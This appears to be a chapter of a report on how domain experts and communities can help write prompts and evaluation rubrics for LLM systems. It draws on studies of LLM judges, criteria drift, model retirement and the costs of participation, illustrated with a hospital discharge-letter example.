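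Training materials may not be enough to prevent these problems. For *Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026), 14 game writers and visual designers in South Korea each spent 40 minutes writing prompts for their own kind of work. All had received tutorials beforehand, and 11 had already used generative AI professionally. The researchers still concluded that live help from facilitators, such as answering questions and guiding demonstrations, was indispensable. This is their impression from running the sessions, since nobody worked without help for comparison. The participants also used ChatGPT-4o, which is now an old model. Still, having someone in the room to answer questions is an easy precaution.

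### Instructions that conflict

Even a single expert can write conflicting instructions. When the seventh-grade teacher asked for hints simple enough for younger students, the hints became too long. With several experts, conflicts are more likely and harder to spot, because each line looks reasonable to the person who wrote it.

Szymanski and colleagues' first group of dietitians asked for separate headings for the "good" and "bad" sides of a food. The second group found those words vague and subjective and changed them to "Health Benefits" and "Considerations", and the new wording stayed. The wording mattered little here, but a team that revises a prompt in successive meetings can easily give the last group the final say on important matters too.

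In the hospital, a doctor might want the letter to include every test result, while a patient representative wants it to fit on one page. If the team puts both instructions in the prompt, the model may leave important results out of one letter and make the next one three pages long. The doctor and the patient representative should settle the priority themselves, for example with "If the letter is longer than a page, leave out normal test results first". They should also add a patient with a very long record to the test cases, since the conflict won't show up with short records.

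Some disagreements about prompts don't need to be settled. PromptHive let each lesson have its own prompt, and each hospital ward could have its own too, though someone would then have to maintain more prompts. Voting on prompts may not help much. PromptHive's users could upvote each other's work, but the prompt that influenced the most colleagues had no votes. Lee and Kahng designed their tool for one person and leave open how a team should resolve disagreements.

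### What newer models have changed

Lee and Kahng's interviewees said that models are now often capable enough, and that the harder task is writing down an organisation's policies and exceptions. This makes domain experts more useful, because they know the exceptions. A nurse, for example, no longer needs to know many tricks for getting a model to cooperate, but she needs to decide exactly what she wants.

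Careless wording can also do more harm with newer models. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that a newer model may follow some kinds of instruction more strictly than its predecessor and interpret ambiguous phrases differently. Suppose the hospital's prompt says "Mention only medicines on the current list". An older model might have ignored this and still told a patient to stop taking a medicine. A stricter one might leave the warning out because the stopped medicine is no longer on the list.

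However, *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of prompting from the user's point of view, still describes it as a skilled process that can challenge experienced users, and notes that slight rephrasing can change the answer. It would be useful to repeat the 2023 chef experiment with a current model to see which of the old mistakes people still make.

### When the model is replaced

Even a carefully tested prompt may stop working when the model changes. According to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), models are usually retired and replaced roughly every 12 months. Some providers also update a model with little warning. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends keeping the application on one model version where possible and rerunning the tests after every update. Staying on one version only postpones the problem, because requests to that version fail once the provider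 shuts it down.

A newer model is usually better overall but can be worse at particular cases. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared successive versions from six model families on judging search results, using the same prompts for each version. New versions got some cases wrong that earlier versions had got right. In nearly all the families, this happened much more often with a rubric-based prompt than with a simpler one. Expert-written prompts tend to be detailed, so they may carry the same risk, although a comparison of two prompts can't show that detail was the cause.

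Many teams don't seem to check whether a prompt still works when they change models. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) analysed changes that open-source developers made when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retired models. An estimated 82% of the switches came after the shutdown date. Only 8% of the changes involved the prompt, and 4.5% of the developers' notes mentioned an evaluation or a set of tests. Some teams may have run tests without mentioning them, and open-source projects may be less careful than hospitals. But a team that changes only the model's name will probably get fluent letters, and may not notice that the new model no longer follows one of the nurses' instructions.

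*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a more careful procedure. The team runs its test cases on the new model, revises the prompts that fail and repeats this until every case passes. It then runs the application's current workload on the new model, adds any new failures to the test cases and starts again. At Tursio, the company that developed the procedure, the first model change took a couple of months, and the procedure has since reduced the work to a couple of weeks.

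The hospital should save a set of the old model's letters before the shutdown, because they are a useful standard for the new model. A developer can then compare old and new letters for the same patients and use the recorded reasons to fix most failures. When a new letter is different but not obviously worse, the developer will need to ask a nurse.

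## Writing evaluation rubrics with experts and communities

A nurse who sees two letters about the same patient can usually say which is better. Writing a rubric is harder, because she has to describe her standards so that a colleague or an LLM judge can apply them without her. For example, all the nurses on a ward would agree that a letter should be clear, but any two of them might disagree about whether a particular letter is clear.

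### From an idea to a score

Social scientists have the same difficulty when they measure something like democracy or ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, borrow a method from political science and apply it to AI. It has three main steps:

1. *Define the concept.* The team narrows a broad idea down to an explicit definition in terms of things that people can observe. "Clear" might mean that patients can tell from the letter which of their medicines changed, when they have to come back and whom to call.
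2. *Turn the definition into an instrument.* This includes the yes-or-no questions, the instructions and examples for whoever answers them, and a rule for combining the answers into a result.
3. *Apply the instrument.* The team picks a sample of letters, say 200, and scores them.

The team then has to check whether the scores mean what it thinks they mean, which often sends it back to an earlier step.

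People who do not program can contribute most to defining what an evaluation measures. Wallach and colleagues give the example of measuring how much demeaning text a system produces. Somebody has to decide which social groups to cover and which patterns count as demeaning, such as comparing people to animals or to a disease. A member of one of those groups can argue for including a pattern without knowing how the software will count it. If the team goes straight to building the software, it still makes these choices, but outsiders have to look for them in the code.

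Nurses can also help with the other two steps. They can supply borderline letters as examples, score some of the letters, and point out that the sample of 200 letters includes nobody who went from the hospital to a care home.

The nurses should also decide how to combine the answers, including which criteria every letter must meet and which are merely desirable. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) reports that when criteria conflicted and the rubric did not settle the conflict, LLM judges without step-by-step reasoning defaulted to the verdict that most criteria supported. By that rule, a letter with the wrong dose would pass if it met nine other criteria.

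### Rubrics for canes, drums and racing boats

The fullest test of this approach concerns pictures. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, asked 27 people from three communities what makes an AI-generated image of an object culturally appropriate. Members of the research team who belonged to each community chose two objects for it:

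- Ten blind or low-vision people in the UK discussed the guide cane, which its user holds diagonally to detect obstacles, and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille.
- Nine people from Tamil Nadu in southern India discussed the Pallanguzhi, a board game played with shells or seeds, and the Mridangam, a two-headed drum.
- Eight people from the neighbouring state of Kerala discussed the Kasavu saree, which is off-white with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat.

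The workshops took place online. Most blind participants brought a sighted friend or relative, and the researcher read out a description of each image. The Indian participants met in groups of four or five. Everyone first said whether each image in a series could represent the object to the public, and why. They then listed the most important things a good image has to show.

The researchers sorted these comments into visible features and reasons. They left out features that participants disagreed about or thought minor, and turned the rest into 48 yes-or-no criteria, five to ten for each object. They used the reasons as headings. People in all three communities wanted the object to look as though it would work, and didn't want it mistaken for something more common. For example, the Mridangam needs the leather straps along its body because players use them to tune it.

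Participants attended a single workshop, and the researchers wrote the final rubrics. Johnson and colleagues openly call this consultation.

To see whether the rubrics captured what people had meant, the researchers applied them by hand to the 84 workshop images. The results matched the participants' majority view on more than 80% of the images. Participants had disagreed with each other on 33% of them, so no rubric could have matched everyone.

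That figure is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. The researchers wrote the rubrics from discussions of these same images, as they acknowledge. The participants also rejected most of the images, so rejecting every image would have matched the majority about 71% of the time. All 16 Mridangam images failed the Mridangam rubric, which still scored 88%. A fairer test would use new images and participants.

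### The guide-cane rubric and its judge

An image of a guide cane passes only if it meets all seven criteria in the rubric. Suppose that an LLM judge is right 95% of the time on each criterion and that its mistakes are independent. The probability that it gets all seven right is

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70.

A flawless cane passes only if the judge gets all seven criteria right, so the judge would wrongly reject 30% of good images. A cane with one flaw passes only if the judge misses that flaw and gets the other six criteria right, which happens about 4% of the time (0.05 × 0.95⁶). Longer rubrics of this kind reject more good work. With 20 criteria, the same judge would pass only 36% of flawless images.

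Johnson and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge on 300 new images from five image generators, with 50 images of each object. The researcher who led the work on each rubric also scored that rubric's images by hand. The results for the guide cane were as follows.

| Criterion | Images that met it, scored by hand | Judge agreed with the researcher | Judge agreed when the image failed |
|---|---|---|---|
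| Not deformed | 82% | 84% | 11% |
| No curved handle | 58% | 87% | 72% |
| Shaped like a long (5-foot) stick | 68% | 72% | 44% |
| Has white sections | 100% | 98% | none failed |
| Has a tip at the bottom | 94% | 95% | 33% |
| Not a wooden walking stick | 100% | 96% | none failed |
| No decorative stripes | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Passes all seven | 40% | 84% | 83% |

The last column shows why a team should not rely on overall agreement. The judge caught only about one in nine of the deformed canes, yet it agreed with the researcher 84% of the time on whether a cane was deformed, mainly because most were not.

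If the judge's mistakes had been independent, as the calculation assumes, agreement rates like these would mean it got all seven criteria right on only about 40% of the images. Its final verdict was still right on 84%, partly because a cane with two flaws fails even if the judge misses one of them.

Across the six objects, GPT-4o's verdict agreed with the researcher's on 78% to 88% of images. But very few images were good, apart from those of guide canes, and no image of the racing boat met all its criteria. So for every object except the cane, a judge that rejected all 50 images would have agreed with the researcher about as often as GPT-4o did, or more often. Such a judge would find no good images, but GPT-4o also recognised only 22% of the good images of the Pallanguzhi.

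The results for individual criteria are more useful. Agreement was above 80% on 44% of the criteria and below 50% on 10%. The judge did well on obvious features such as colour and badly on shapes, arrangements and materials. It agreed with the researcher only 39% of the time on whether the braille was valid (dots in cells of two columns and three or four rows). Participants had often considered the features it got wrong very important.

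GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the researchers didn't tune it, so a current model would probably do better. The hospital can still use the method. A nurse scores 50 letters by hand, and the team compares her scores with the judge's on each criterion, looking separately at the letters that failed. If the judge misses most of the letters that lack a phone number, ordinary code can check for one. A person has to keep checking whether warnings would frighten patients if the judge can't identify the ones that would.

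#### When two people read the same rubric differently

A second researcher, who had not met the participants, also scored the images. For the guide cane, this researcher's final verdicts matched the first researcher's on only 64% of images, while the LLM judge's matched on more. For each of the other five objects, the two researchers agreed on between 88% and 100% of images.

Some of the disagreement came from loose wording. The cane "must have sections that are a white color", and the second researcher thought this meant at least two sections, when one was enough. Other cases were harder to fix. The Kasavu saree must not have "heavy embellishments". The researcher who had run the workshop remembered that participants were happy with decoration on the border but not on the rest of the cloth. The second researcher did not know this and allowed no decoration at all.

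A nurse who writes "no alarming language" will likewise have particular letters in mind. She should attach two or three of them to the criterion, along with her reason. Asking a language model to clarify the wording does not seem to be enough. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that this made LLM judges agree more with each other, but not with people. Judges may also fail to follow a clearly worded criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), they often kept the same verdict after researchers reversed a criterion's meaning.

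### What experts, users and models each write

To test whether a model could replace the workshops, Johnson and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write a rubric for each object. Its rubric for the Kasavu saree was close to the community's, except that it allowed silk. The Mridangam rubric left out the black circle in the middle of each drumhead, which gives the drum its tone. The braille notetaker rubric required the device to "include a screen or output display for visual feedback", although many notetakers have no screen because their users could not see one.

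The guide cane had to have a red band, even though workshop participants had explained that a red band often means the person using the cane is deafblind. An image of an ordinary guide cane should not need one.

A better-informed model could correct such mistakes, but accuracy alone doesn't determine which of several correct versions a community prefers. For example, braille notetakers have either an ordinary typing keyboard or a braille keyboard. Blind participants consistently preferred to see the braille keyboard because it draws attention to reading and writing by touch, though the final rubric accepts both.

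#### Dietitians and teachers compared with their clients

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria from three sources: five dietitians and five maths teachers, ten people who had received dietary advice or help with maths, and five language models. All wrote criteria for three tasks in their field, first from the prompt alone and then after seeing three answers.

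One task was to advise someone about breakfast cereal. A dietitian asked for cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the values for fibre and protein. A client wanted every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. A model generated the criterion "a detailed assessment and potential impact of added sugars". Only the dietitian's criterion specifies what makes a recommendation good. The models' criteria mostly restated the task, whereas the clients paid more attention to layout and plain language.

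After seeing the answers, experts and models sometimes wrote conflicting criteria. One model added that the answer should explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, a measure of how fast food raises blood sugar, while a dietitian wrote that it should not use the term. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step so that the student could try it, while a model wrote that the hint should break down all the next steps. An LLM judge using the model's rubric would have marked the teacher's preferred hint as incomplete.

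The groups were small, and the models, which date from 2024, were deliberately given minimal instructions. Szymanski and colleagues also did not test whether any set of criteria led to more accurate scores.

#### Do human-written criteria improve the scores?

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RubricBench*, although with trained annotators instead of a community. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one, and had LLM judges pick between them. Seven models were right 47% to 60% of the time with rubrics they wrote themselves and 73% to 85% of the time with human-written ones, with each model gaining 22 to 28 percentage points. Having the models write more rubrics or refine them repeatedly did not close the gap.

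In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric rewarded an answer that asked for the rate, while the machine-written rubric rewarded one that assumed 3% and did the sum correctly. Similarly, a model-written rubric for discharge letters might check whether each letter gives an appointment date, and so favour letters that invent one.

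The gap is probably smaller in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. People also decided which answer in each pair was right, which may have given human-written rubrics an advantage. Stronger models have come out since. But the models often missed criteria that people had written. The best of five methods for generating rubrics recovered 54% of the human criteria, and it started from some general criteria written by people. *RubricRAG* (2026) found a similar weakness in medicine, where generated rubrics missed the detailed clinical criteria that experts had written.

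Szymanski and colleagues suggest dividing the work among experts, ordinary users and models according to what each does best. Experts would write criteria before anyone sees an output and return later if the budget allows. Ordinary users would contribute during usability tests, which most teams run anyway. Models would draft the routine checks and help people turn vague complaints into yes-or-no criteria. Nobody has yet tried this arrangement in a working project.

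Teams can save effort by showing people a machine-written rubric and asking what is wrong with it, an option Johnson and colleagues mention. If people find only small mistakes, as with the saree, a short session may be enough. If they find mistakes like those in the notetaker rubric, the team should start the rubric again with them. People may correct what is on the page and forget what is missing, so it would be sensible to ask for their own list first.

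### Criteria drift

Even people who know the subject well cannot write the whole rubric in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers use a tool to write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The model's task was to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them. The developers chose criteria, often from a list the tool suggested, and rated outputs thumbs up or thumbs down. The tool then looked for checks that agreed with their ratings.

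The developers' criteria kept changing as they worked, which Shankar and colleagues named criteria drift. Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of mistakes, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two people had required everything the model picked out to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require this only of most items.

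Looking at outputs also showed that people could mean different things by the same words. The developers all wanted to keep hashtags out of the results, but for a tweet containing "#Nike", one wanted Nike left out of the list and another wanted it included without the symbol. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

The developers needed criteria for grading the outputs, but had to start grading to find out what those criteria were. One developer twice gave an output a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades. If a team treats such grades as correct answers, it will train its judge to reproduce an opinion the developer no longer holds.

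This was a small study of developers, with sessions of up to 40 minutes and a model that is now very old. But Szymanski and colleagues saw drift among dietitians, teachers and their clients too. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after an answer recommended it. Companies revise their rubrics for similar reasons. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, changed a criterion that flagged any reply with three praising phrases close together as excessive praise.

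#### Learning, or lowering the standard?

Adding a criterion after seeing a new mistake is usually a sign of learning. The change from "all proper nouns" to "most proper nouns" is harder to interpret. The developers may have realised that their rule was too strict, or got used to what the model could do. A nurse who reads 50 letters without a phone number might likewise stop expecting one.

Seeing outputs can also lead people to overlook what is missing from them. Before seeing any answers, Szymanski and colleagues' dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the client follow-up questions and none about visual formatting. After seeing the answers, they wrote an average of 0.6 about follow-up questions and 1.4 about formatting. They had not necessarily changed their minds, since their earlier criteria still stood, but a team that showed them the answers first might never have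 heard about follow-up questions. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators tended to treat dense answers with many references as good, whether or not the references were credible.

Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by having annotators write criteria without seeing the answers. Those rubrics led to large gains, which shows that criteria written in advance can be very good. The researchers still tried some of the rubrics on other answers before using them.

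The practical rule is to write criteria before people see outputs and to revise them afterwards. The hospital could do it like this:

1. Nurses and patients each write their own criteria, working from patient records and experience, before they see a generated letter.
2. They read about 20 letters, including some bad ones. One of the developers in Shankar and colleagues' study wished the tool had made everyone look at 20 examples first.
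3. They revise the criteria and note which letter led to each change. One bad letter is enough reason to add a criterion. To relax one, they should have a reason to do with patients, and "the program can't manage it" is not such a reason.
4. They score the earlier letters again with the new criteria, then try the rubric on letters that nobody used in revising it.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because people form them partly in response to the outputs. A new model or prompt can produce new kinds of mistakes, so the nurses should read a fresh batch of letters whenever either changes. Teachers sometimes do the same with essays, adjusting the marking scheme halfway through a pile and then re-marking the earlier ones.

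### When the people writing the rubric disagree

Some disagreements disappear once people look at an example together, as with the white sections of the cane. When people disagree about what they want, a team can drop the criterion, vote on it, talk it through or keep more than one rubric. No study seems to have compared these options directly, so the choice depends mostly on how each one affects the people whose preferences aren't adopted.

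Johnson and colleagues dropped contested criteria. Participants disagreed about whether an image of a guide cane with red reflective tape was appropriate, so the rubric does not mention the tape. This was quick and kept the rubric short. But the omission favors participants who didn't mind the tape, because images with it now pass. It also doesn't help a deafblind person who needs an image of a cane with a red band, since a plain white cane passes too. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out contested criteria can reproduce dominant views. The risk is greatest when a criterion matters a great deal to a few people.

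Voting keeps the criterion if enough people want it, and everyone can see how the decision was made. It works well for questions such as whether the phone number should go at the top or the bottom of the letter. But if one participant in ten is deafblind, that person may lose every vote about red bands. Averaging people's scores has a similar problem, because a group's average may be a poor guide to what any one member would choose. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* used 2,707 comparisons between pairs of answers that people had scored on several criteria. When the researchers replaced raters' own scores with the average of their peers' scores, the share of comparisons in which the scores contradicted the human verdict rose from 0.6% to 28.8%.

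Deliberation takes longer but can uncover a solution that nobody had proposed. For example, a doctor may want every test result in the letter for the family doctor's benefit, while a patient representative may want a single page because some people panic at unfamiliar numbers. A separate page for the family doctor would satisfy both. In the Indian workshops, facilitators asked people who disagreed to explain their views to each other but did not insist on consensus. Not requiring consensus seems wise, particularly in a hospital, where a junior nurse may say they agree with a consultant just to end the meeting. Even a unanimous score can be worth discussing, because the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* sometimes gave the same score for different reasons.

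Keeping several rubrics makes sense when people need different things and the system can provide them. Suppose 100 images of canes meet all seven criteria and 30 of them have a red band. The rubric that ignores the band passes all 100. A rubric for ordinary guide canes that forbids the band passes 70, and one for deafblind users that requires it passes 30. Someone choosing an image generator would learn more from the 70 and the 30 than from the 100. As with separate prompts, somebody has to maintain all the rubrics and decide which one applies to each request. Separate rubrics also cannot settle a disagreement about a single letter that every patient will receive.

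For the discharge letters, the hospital could put layout to a vote, keep separate criteria for wards whose patients have different needs, and set aside time to discuss anything that could harm a patient. It should drop a criterion only if nobody would be much worse off without it, and keep a list of the dropped criteria and who objected to dropping them. If complaints about one of them come in, the hospital can use the list to see whom to invite back.

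## What participation costs and who pays

A team can plan for experts to do most of the work on a system but end up doing most of it without them, because experts have too little time. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case. In the summer of 2025, Szymanski joined a small team at a private American university for 12 weeks, attended its meetings but led none of its work, and recorded 70.8 hours of observation.

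The team building InstructAI, a chatbot that advises university teachers on problems in their classes, consisted of a project manager, a technical lead and a software engineer. The experts were mostly consultants from the university's teaching centre, who give this kind of advice in person. A scholar from the centre set the project's aims.

### How the team ran short of experts

The team first needed examples of good advice, both to train the model further and to compare its answers against. They considered recording the centre's daily consultations but gave up the idea, because the centre would have had to ask every client for consent and people might have spoken less openly about their difficulties. This obstacle was more about trust than time, but most of the later ones were about time.

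Next, the team staged consultations in which its own members and people who had taught classes played the clients. It could recruit only four participants because of time and scheduling. The transcripts needed a lot of editing because they were full of filler words and very short replies. People also talk to a consultant differently from how they type to a chatbot.

For the third attempt, the team reversed the roles. A chatbot played a teacher with a problem, and the experts typed the advice. Eighteen experts did this for hourly pay, whenever it suited them, and produced over 130 dialogues. These were enough for evaluation but too few and too similar for training. Instead of asking the experts for more, the team generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues modelled on theirs. It had no time to check these directly, so it checked only the answers of the model trained on them.

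The team also drafted its own criteria for good advice from online guides, but the criteria seemed too generic. The project manager guessed that an LLM judge would be a six out of ten with the team's criteria and a nine with the experts' help. The team therefore held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts. The experts edited the draft, compared the judge's scores with their own opinions and tried the chatbot. But they could not immediately see how a new wording would change the scores, and their edits remained minor.

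Finally, the experts were supposed to rate the chatbot's answers. For each one they had to read a whole conversation, decide which criteria applied, give a score and justify it. This was so tedious that the developers took over, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how the experts would judge. An LLM judge did much of the remaining rating. The developers adjusted its prompt until its rankings came closer to the human ones, though any edit to the prompt could still change its scores.

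By this point the experts influenced the ratings mainly through small edits to a rubric that other people, and a model, applied. The developers also decided which criteria mattered. They considered dropping any criterion on which nearly all the scores were perfect, because it did not help them tell two models apart. That is sensible when choosing between models, but a criterion can be worth keeping even if every version passes it. For example, a hospital should keep checking that letters name the right patient even after two prompts both get it right.

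Each of these changes was a reasonable response to a real difficulty, and nobody set out to reduce the experts' role. It is unclear whether the changes made the chatbot worse, because nobody built a version with more expert input for comparison, and the observation ended before the chatbot went into regular use.

### What the experts found hard

The team designed the task to be convenient, and experts could choose when to type advice to the simulated teacher, but the work was still tiring and repetitive. One expert tried to do 15 to 20 minutes at a time and got through only two or three conversations before the problems began to repeat. This expert looked for unusual problems to stay interested, and would have preferred speaking to typing.

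In the workshops, the LLM judge scored the chatbot, and the experts were supposed to improve the judge's criteria. Several lost track of this task and kept thinking about what they would like the chatbot to do. One said, "It took me a minute to figure out what we were actually doing." Another wanted to see the criteria beforehand, to have time to connect them with work experience. A third suggested editing the criteria live and watching the scores change.

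These requests would take the team fairly little work. Someone could send the hospital nurses two letters and a draft rubric a few days before the workshop. At the start of the workshop, the nurses could change one criterion and see a letter's score go up or down. They would probably understand the judge better from this than from a presentation.

The experts were also uneasy about giving away what they knew. One half-joked about supplying "all my tips and tricks" to a system that was trying to take their job. Most doubted that a chatbot could replace them, because people who come for advice on teaching often confide in the consultant and need to trust that what they say stays private. The experts were more willing to help colleagues at their own university than they would have been to help a company. However, the project was using their advice to make synthetic dialogues and train a model,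 after which nobody could easily trace a piece of advice back to the person who gave it.

Szymanski and colleagues interviewed only people who had taken part. Experts who declined because they were too busy or worried about their jobs might have described the burdens of taking part very differently.

### A budget for nine hours of expertise

Three 90-minute workshops with two experts each take nine expert-hours. The budget below adds the work around the workshops. It assumes that six different experts took part and two staff members ran each session. Only the first row comes entirely from the study.

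| Item | Expert hours | Staff hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three 90-minute workshops, two experts in each | 9 | 0 | Reported |
| Facilitation by two members of staff | 0 | 9 | Length reported, staffing assumed |
| Preparation: draft criteria, sample outputs, judge scores, a rehearsal | 0 | 24 | Assumed |
| Training: an hour of reading and practice for each expert | 6 | 4 | Assumed |
| Recruitment, scheduling and payment | 3 | 9 | Assumed |
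| Follow-up: combining the edits, testing the judge again, an hour for each expert to check the result | 6 | 14 | Assumed |
| Total | 24 | 60 | |

The total is 84 hours, more than nine times the original figure. The assumptions could easily be wrong, but halving every one of them still leaves about 46 hours. The real team does not seem to have done the training or the experts' final check in this form. The estimate includes both because the experts' complaints suggest that leaving them out was not worth the time it saved.

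The cost in money depends on the experts' hourly rate. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reports that specialists get $100 an hour or more for such work. At $100 an hour for experts and an assumed $50 for staff, the workshops and everything around them would cost $5,400, including $900 for the nine hours in the room. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate for civil rights attorneys. With experts at $400 an hour, the total would be $12,600.

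Much of the work is preparation that only has to be done once. A fourth workshop with two new experts could reuse the materials, so under the same assumptions it would take about 14 hours, compared with an average of 28 for the first three. A team that has already done the preparation should therefore be reluctant to leave out the night nurses or the patients to save money.

The follow-up may well take longer than the table assumes. In *ProfBench* (2025), a set of tests for language models, paid professionals wrote around 15 to 60 criteria for each task. The professionals had all passed a test of their expertise, but reviewers still marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. At that rate, a rubric of 30 criteria would need about 12 reworked, sometimes more than once.

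The table also leaves out the rest of the chatbot project. One expert described spending 5 to 10 minutes on each simulated conversation. If the others worked at the same pace, the 130 conversations took about 11 to 22 hours in total. The scholar from the teaching centre also had two regular meetings a week with the developers, one of 30 minutes and one of 75. Over 12 weeks these came to 21 hours, more than twice the combined time all the experts spent in the workshops.

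Costs like these help explain why teams turn to models. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined how research papers on language technology describe the people who label data or judge outputs. Twelve researchers coded 41 papers by hand, which cost about €6,300 in staff time, or roughly €150 a paper. A language model then coded 1,603 papers for €8,300, or about €5 each. The researchers could trust the model's results only because they had the hand-coded papers to check them against. The model also mostly had to find facts in a text, which are easier to check than the quality of advice to a struggling teacher.

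The hospital also needs someone to cover for the nurses. If they attend during a shift and nobody replaces them, their colleagues have more work and patients get less attention. Nurses who attend after a shift give up their own free time, even if the hospital pays them for the hour. A complete budget would include replacement staff.

### Organisers' unseen work

Some work around participation never gets into a budget. In *Negotiating Extra Work*, Weiler, Paluch and colleagues (2025) examined three case studies in health research for tasks that were essential to a project but missing from its plan. They found such tasks before, during and after projects, at their edges, and entirely outside their scope.

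In Peru, researchers wanted to work with mothers to design ways to improve young children's nutrition. The researchers looked after the children during the workshops so that the mothers could concentrate. They also interviewed people over WhatsApp, and some answers reached Europe around midnight because of the time difference. In Austria, a project on mobility included people with phobias and compulsive disorders, some of whom could take part only through intermediaries and at particular times. One researcher said at a workshop on these experiences, "I want to quit doing healthcare research."

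Researchers in Germany and Switzerland trained a group of older people to interview their neighbours about care. The group concluded that it wanted a trolley in the neighbourhood where people could have a coffee and learn what help was available. The researchers helped with the trolley, although they were supposed to be studying digital technology and the work would be hard to publish in their field. The older people later helped plan the digital platform that the researchers wanted.

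In the same project, the researchers helped a local doctor with a public event about electronic health records. They hoped he would later let them do research in his practice, but he had not promised to. Weiler and colleagues describe such work as an investment with an uncertain return. It can build trust, but it takes time from the project's own tasks. Not every team has time for it. The doctoral researchers in Germany had a lot of freedom in how they used their time, but a British student with three or four years to finish a thesis would have much less.

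Weiler and colleagues chose cases that illustrated extra work well, and they did not count the hours it took. The cases therefore show what kinds of work a plan can miss, but not how much time to set aside for it. A team could find out by having its organisers log their time during the first workshop.

In projects that depend on volunteers, much of this work falls on the people who connect the organisers with a community. In *The Human Labour of Data Work*, Hall, Dalal and colleagues (2025) describe building World Wide Dishes, a collection of information and pictures for testing what AI systems know about food. After a month-long campaign in April 2024, it contained 765 dishes from 106 countries. The contributors were unpaid, and the project relied on "community ambassadors" from the regions concerned.

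General appeals on social media brought in few dishes, so the ambassadors wrote to people one by one. They also ran WhatsApp groups and office hours. They pointed out that people could translate the university's consent form and still not understand it. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where contributors could not reach the website over the mobile network, an ambassador filled in the forms for them. Many people had uploaded pictures from the internet without a suitable licence, so ambassadors had to explain copyright. The organisers still had to delete pictures whose origin remained unclear.

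The project saved money by not paying contributors, but this made recruiting harder for the ambassadors. Some were careful about whom they asked, because they were essentially asking friends and relatives to work for nothing. Hall and colleagues were nearly all organisers and ambassadors, so they know this work well, but the contributors did not get to say what they thought of the arrangement.

Other groups are hard to recruit even with money. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026), a year-long study of AI in cancer treatment, needed specialists in radiation therapy, who had very little time and did not care much about payment. Many also suspected that the researchers were there to help AI replace them. The researchers spent months advising on the clinicians' AI projects without asking for anything in return. Eventually 42 professionals took part,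 including 15 radiation oncologists, a specialty with only about 5,000 members in the United States.

Nobody can say how many people would have joined without those months of free advice. But a team that reads only the list of activities (24 interviews, five workshops and 52 think-aloud sessions) would badly underestimate how much work a similar study takes.

### Asking the same people again

Even reasonable requests to participate can wear people out when they get too many, which researchers call research fatigue. Nobody seems to have measured it in AI projects, but health researchers have studied it.

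*Kuchoka* (Cherop, Naanyu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 327 people in Mosoriot, a community in western Kenya where universities and the health ministry have run many studies. Of those surveyed, 56.3% said that taking part in health research had at some point exhausted them physically, emotionally or mentally. The share was 25% among people who had taken part once and 65% among those who had taken part at least twice. After adjusting for age, sex, the research setting and several other factors, the odds of fatigue were still almost four times as high in the second group (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 8.3).

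Fatigue was also much more common among people who remembered being asked personal questions (71%, compared with 23% of the others). It may affect the quality of answers too. People who said they had answered in a certain way because a study was taking longer than expected were more likely to report fatigue (65% compared with 46%).

These figures are rough. People counted as fatigued if they had felt exhausted in even one way, and the questionnaire was not an established scale. The survey was meant for people who had been in more than two projects, but 71 respondents reported only one. It was held at the local chief's office in 2014 and 2015, and those most tired of research may not have gone. Still, the difference in fatigue between people who took part once and those who took part repeatedly is large, and it fits what researchers report from other places.

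One of these reports suggests why the requests fall on so few people. A Kenyan academic interviewed for *Towards Ethical International Research Partnerships in Gender-Based Violence Research* explained that the go-betweens who find survivors of violence for researchers may always send "the same ten people", because they are articulate and reliably turn up. The academic said one survivor had complained that the researcher was the fiftieth person to interview them. *What does it mean to conduct ethical research after disasters?* describes a scientist who lived in temporary housing in an affected village after Japan's 2011 earthquake and tsunami and received surveys several times a month.

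AI projects could easily do the same to small groups. Few deafblind people can comment on pictures of canes, for instance, and several companies might want a rubric from them in the same year. Within the hospital, the two nurses who write well and never miss a meeting will probably get every invitation, and they will become less and less typical of the nurses who have to use the program.

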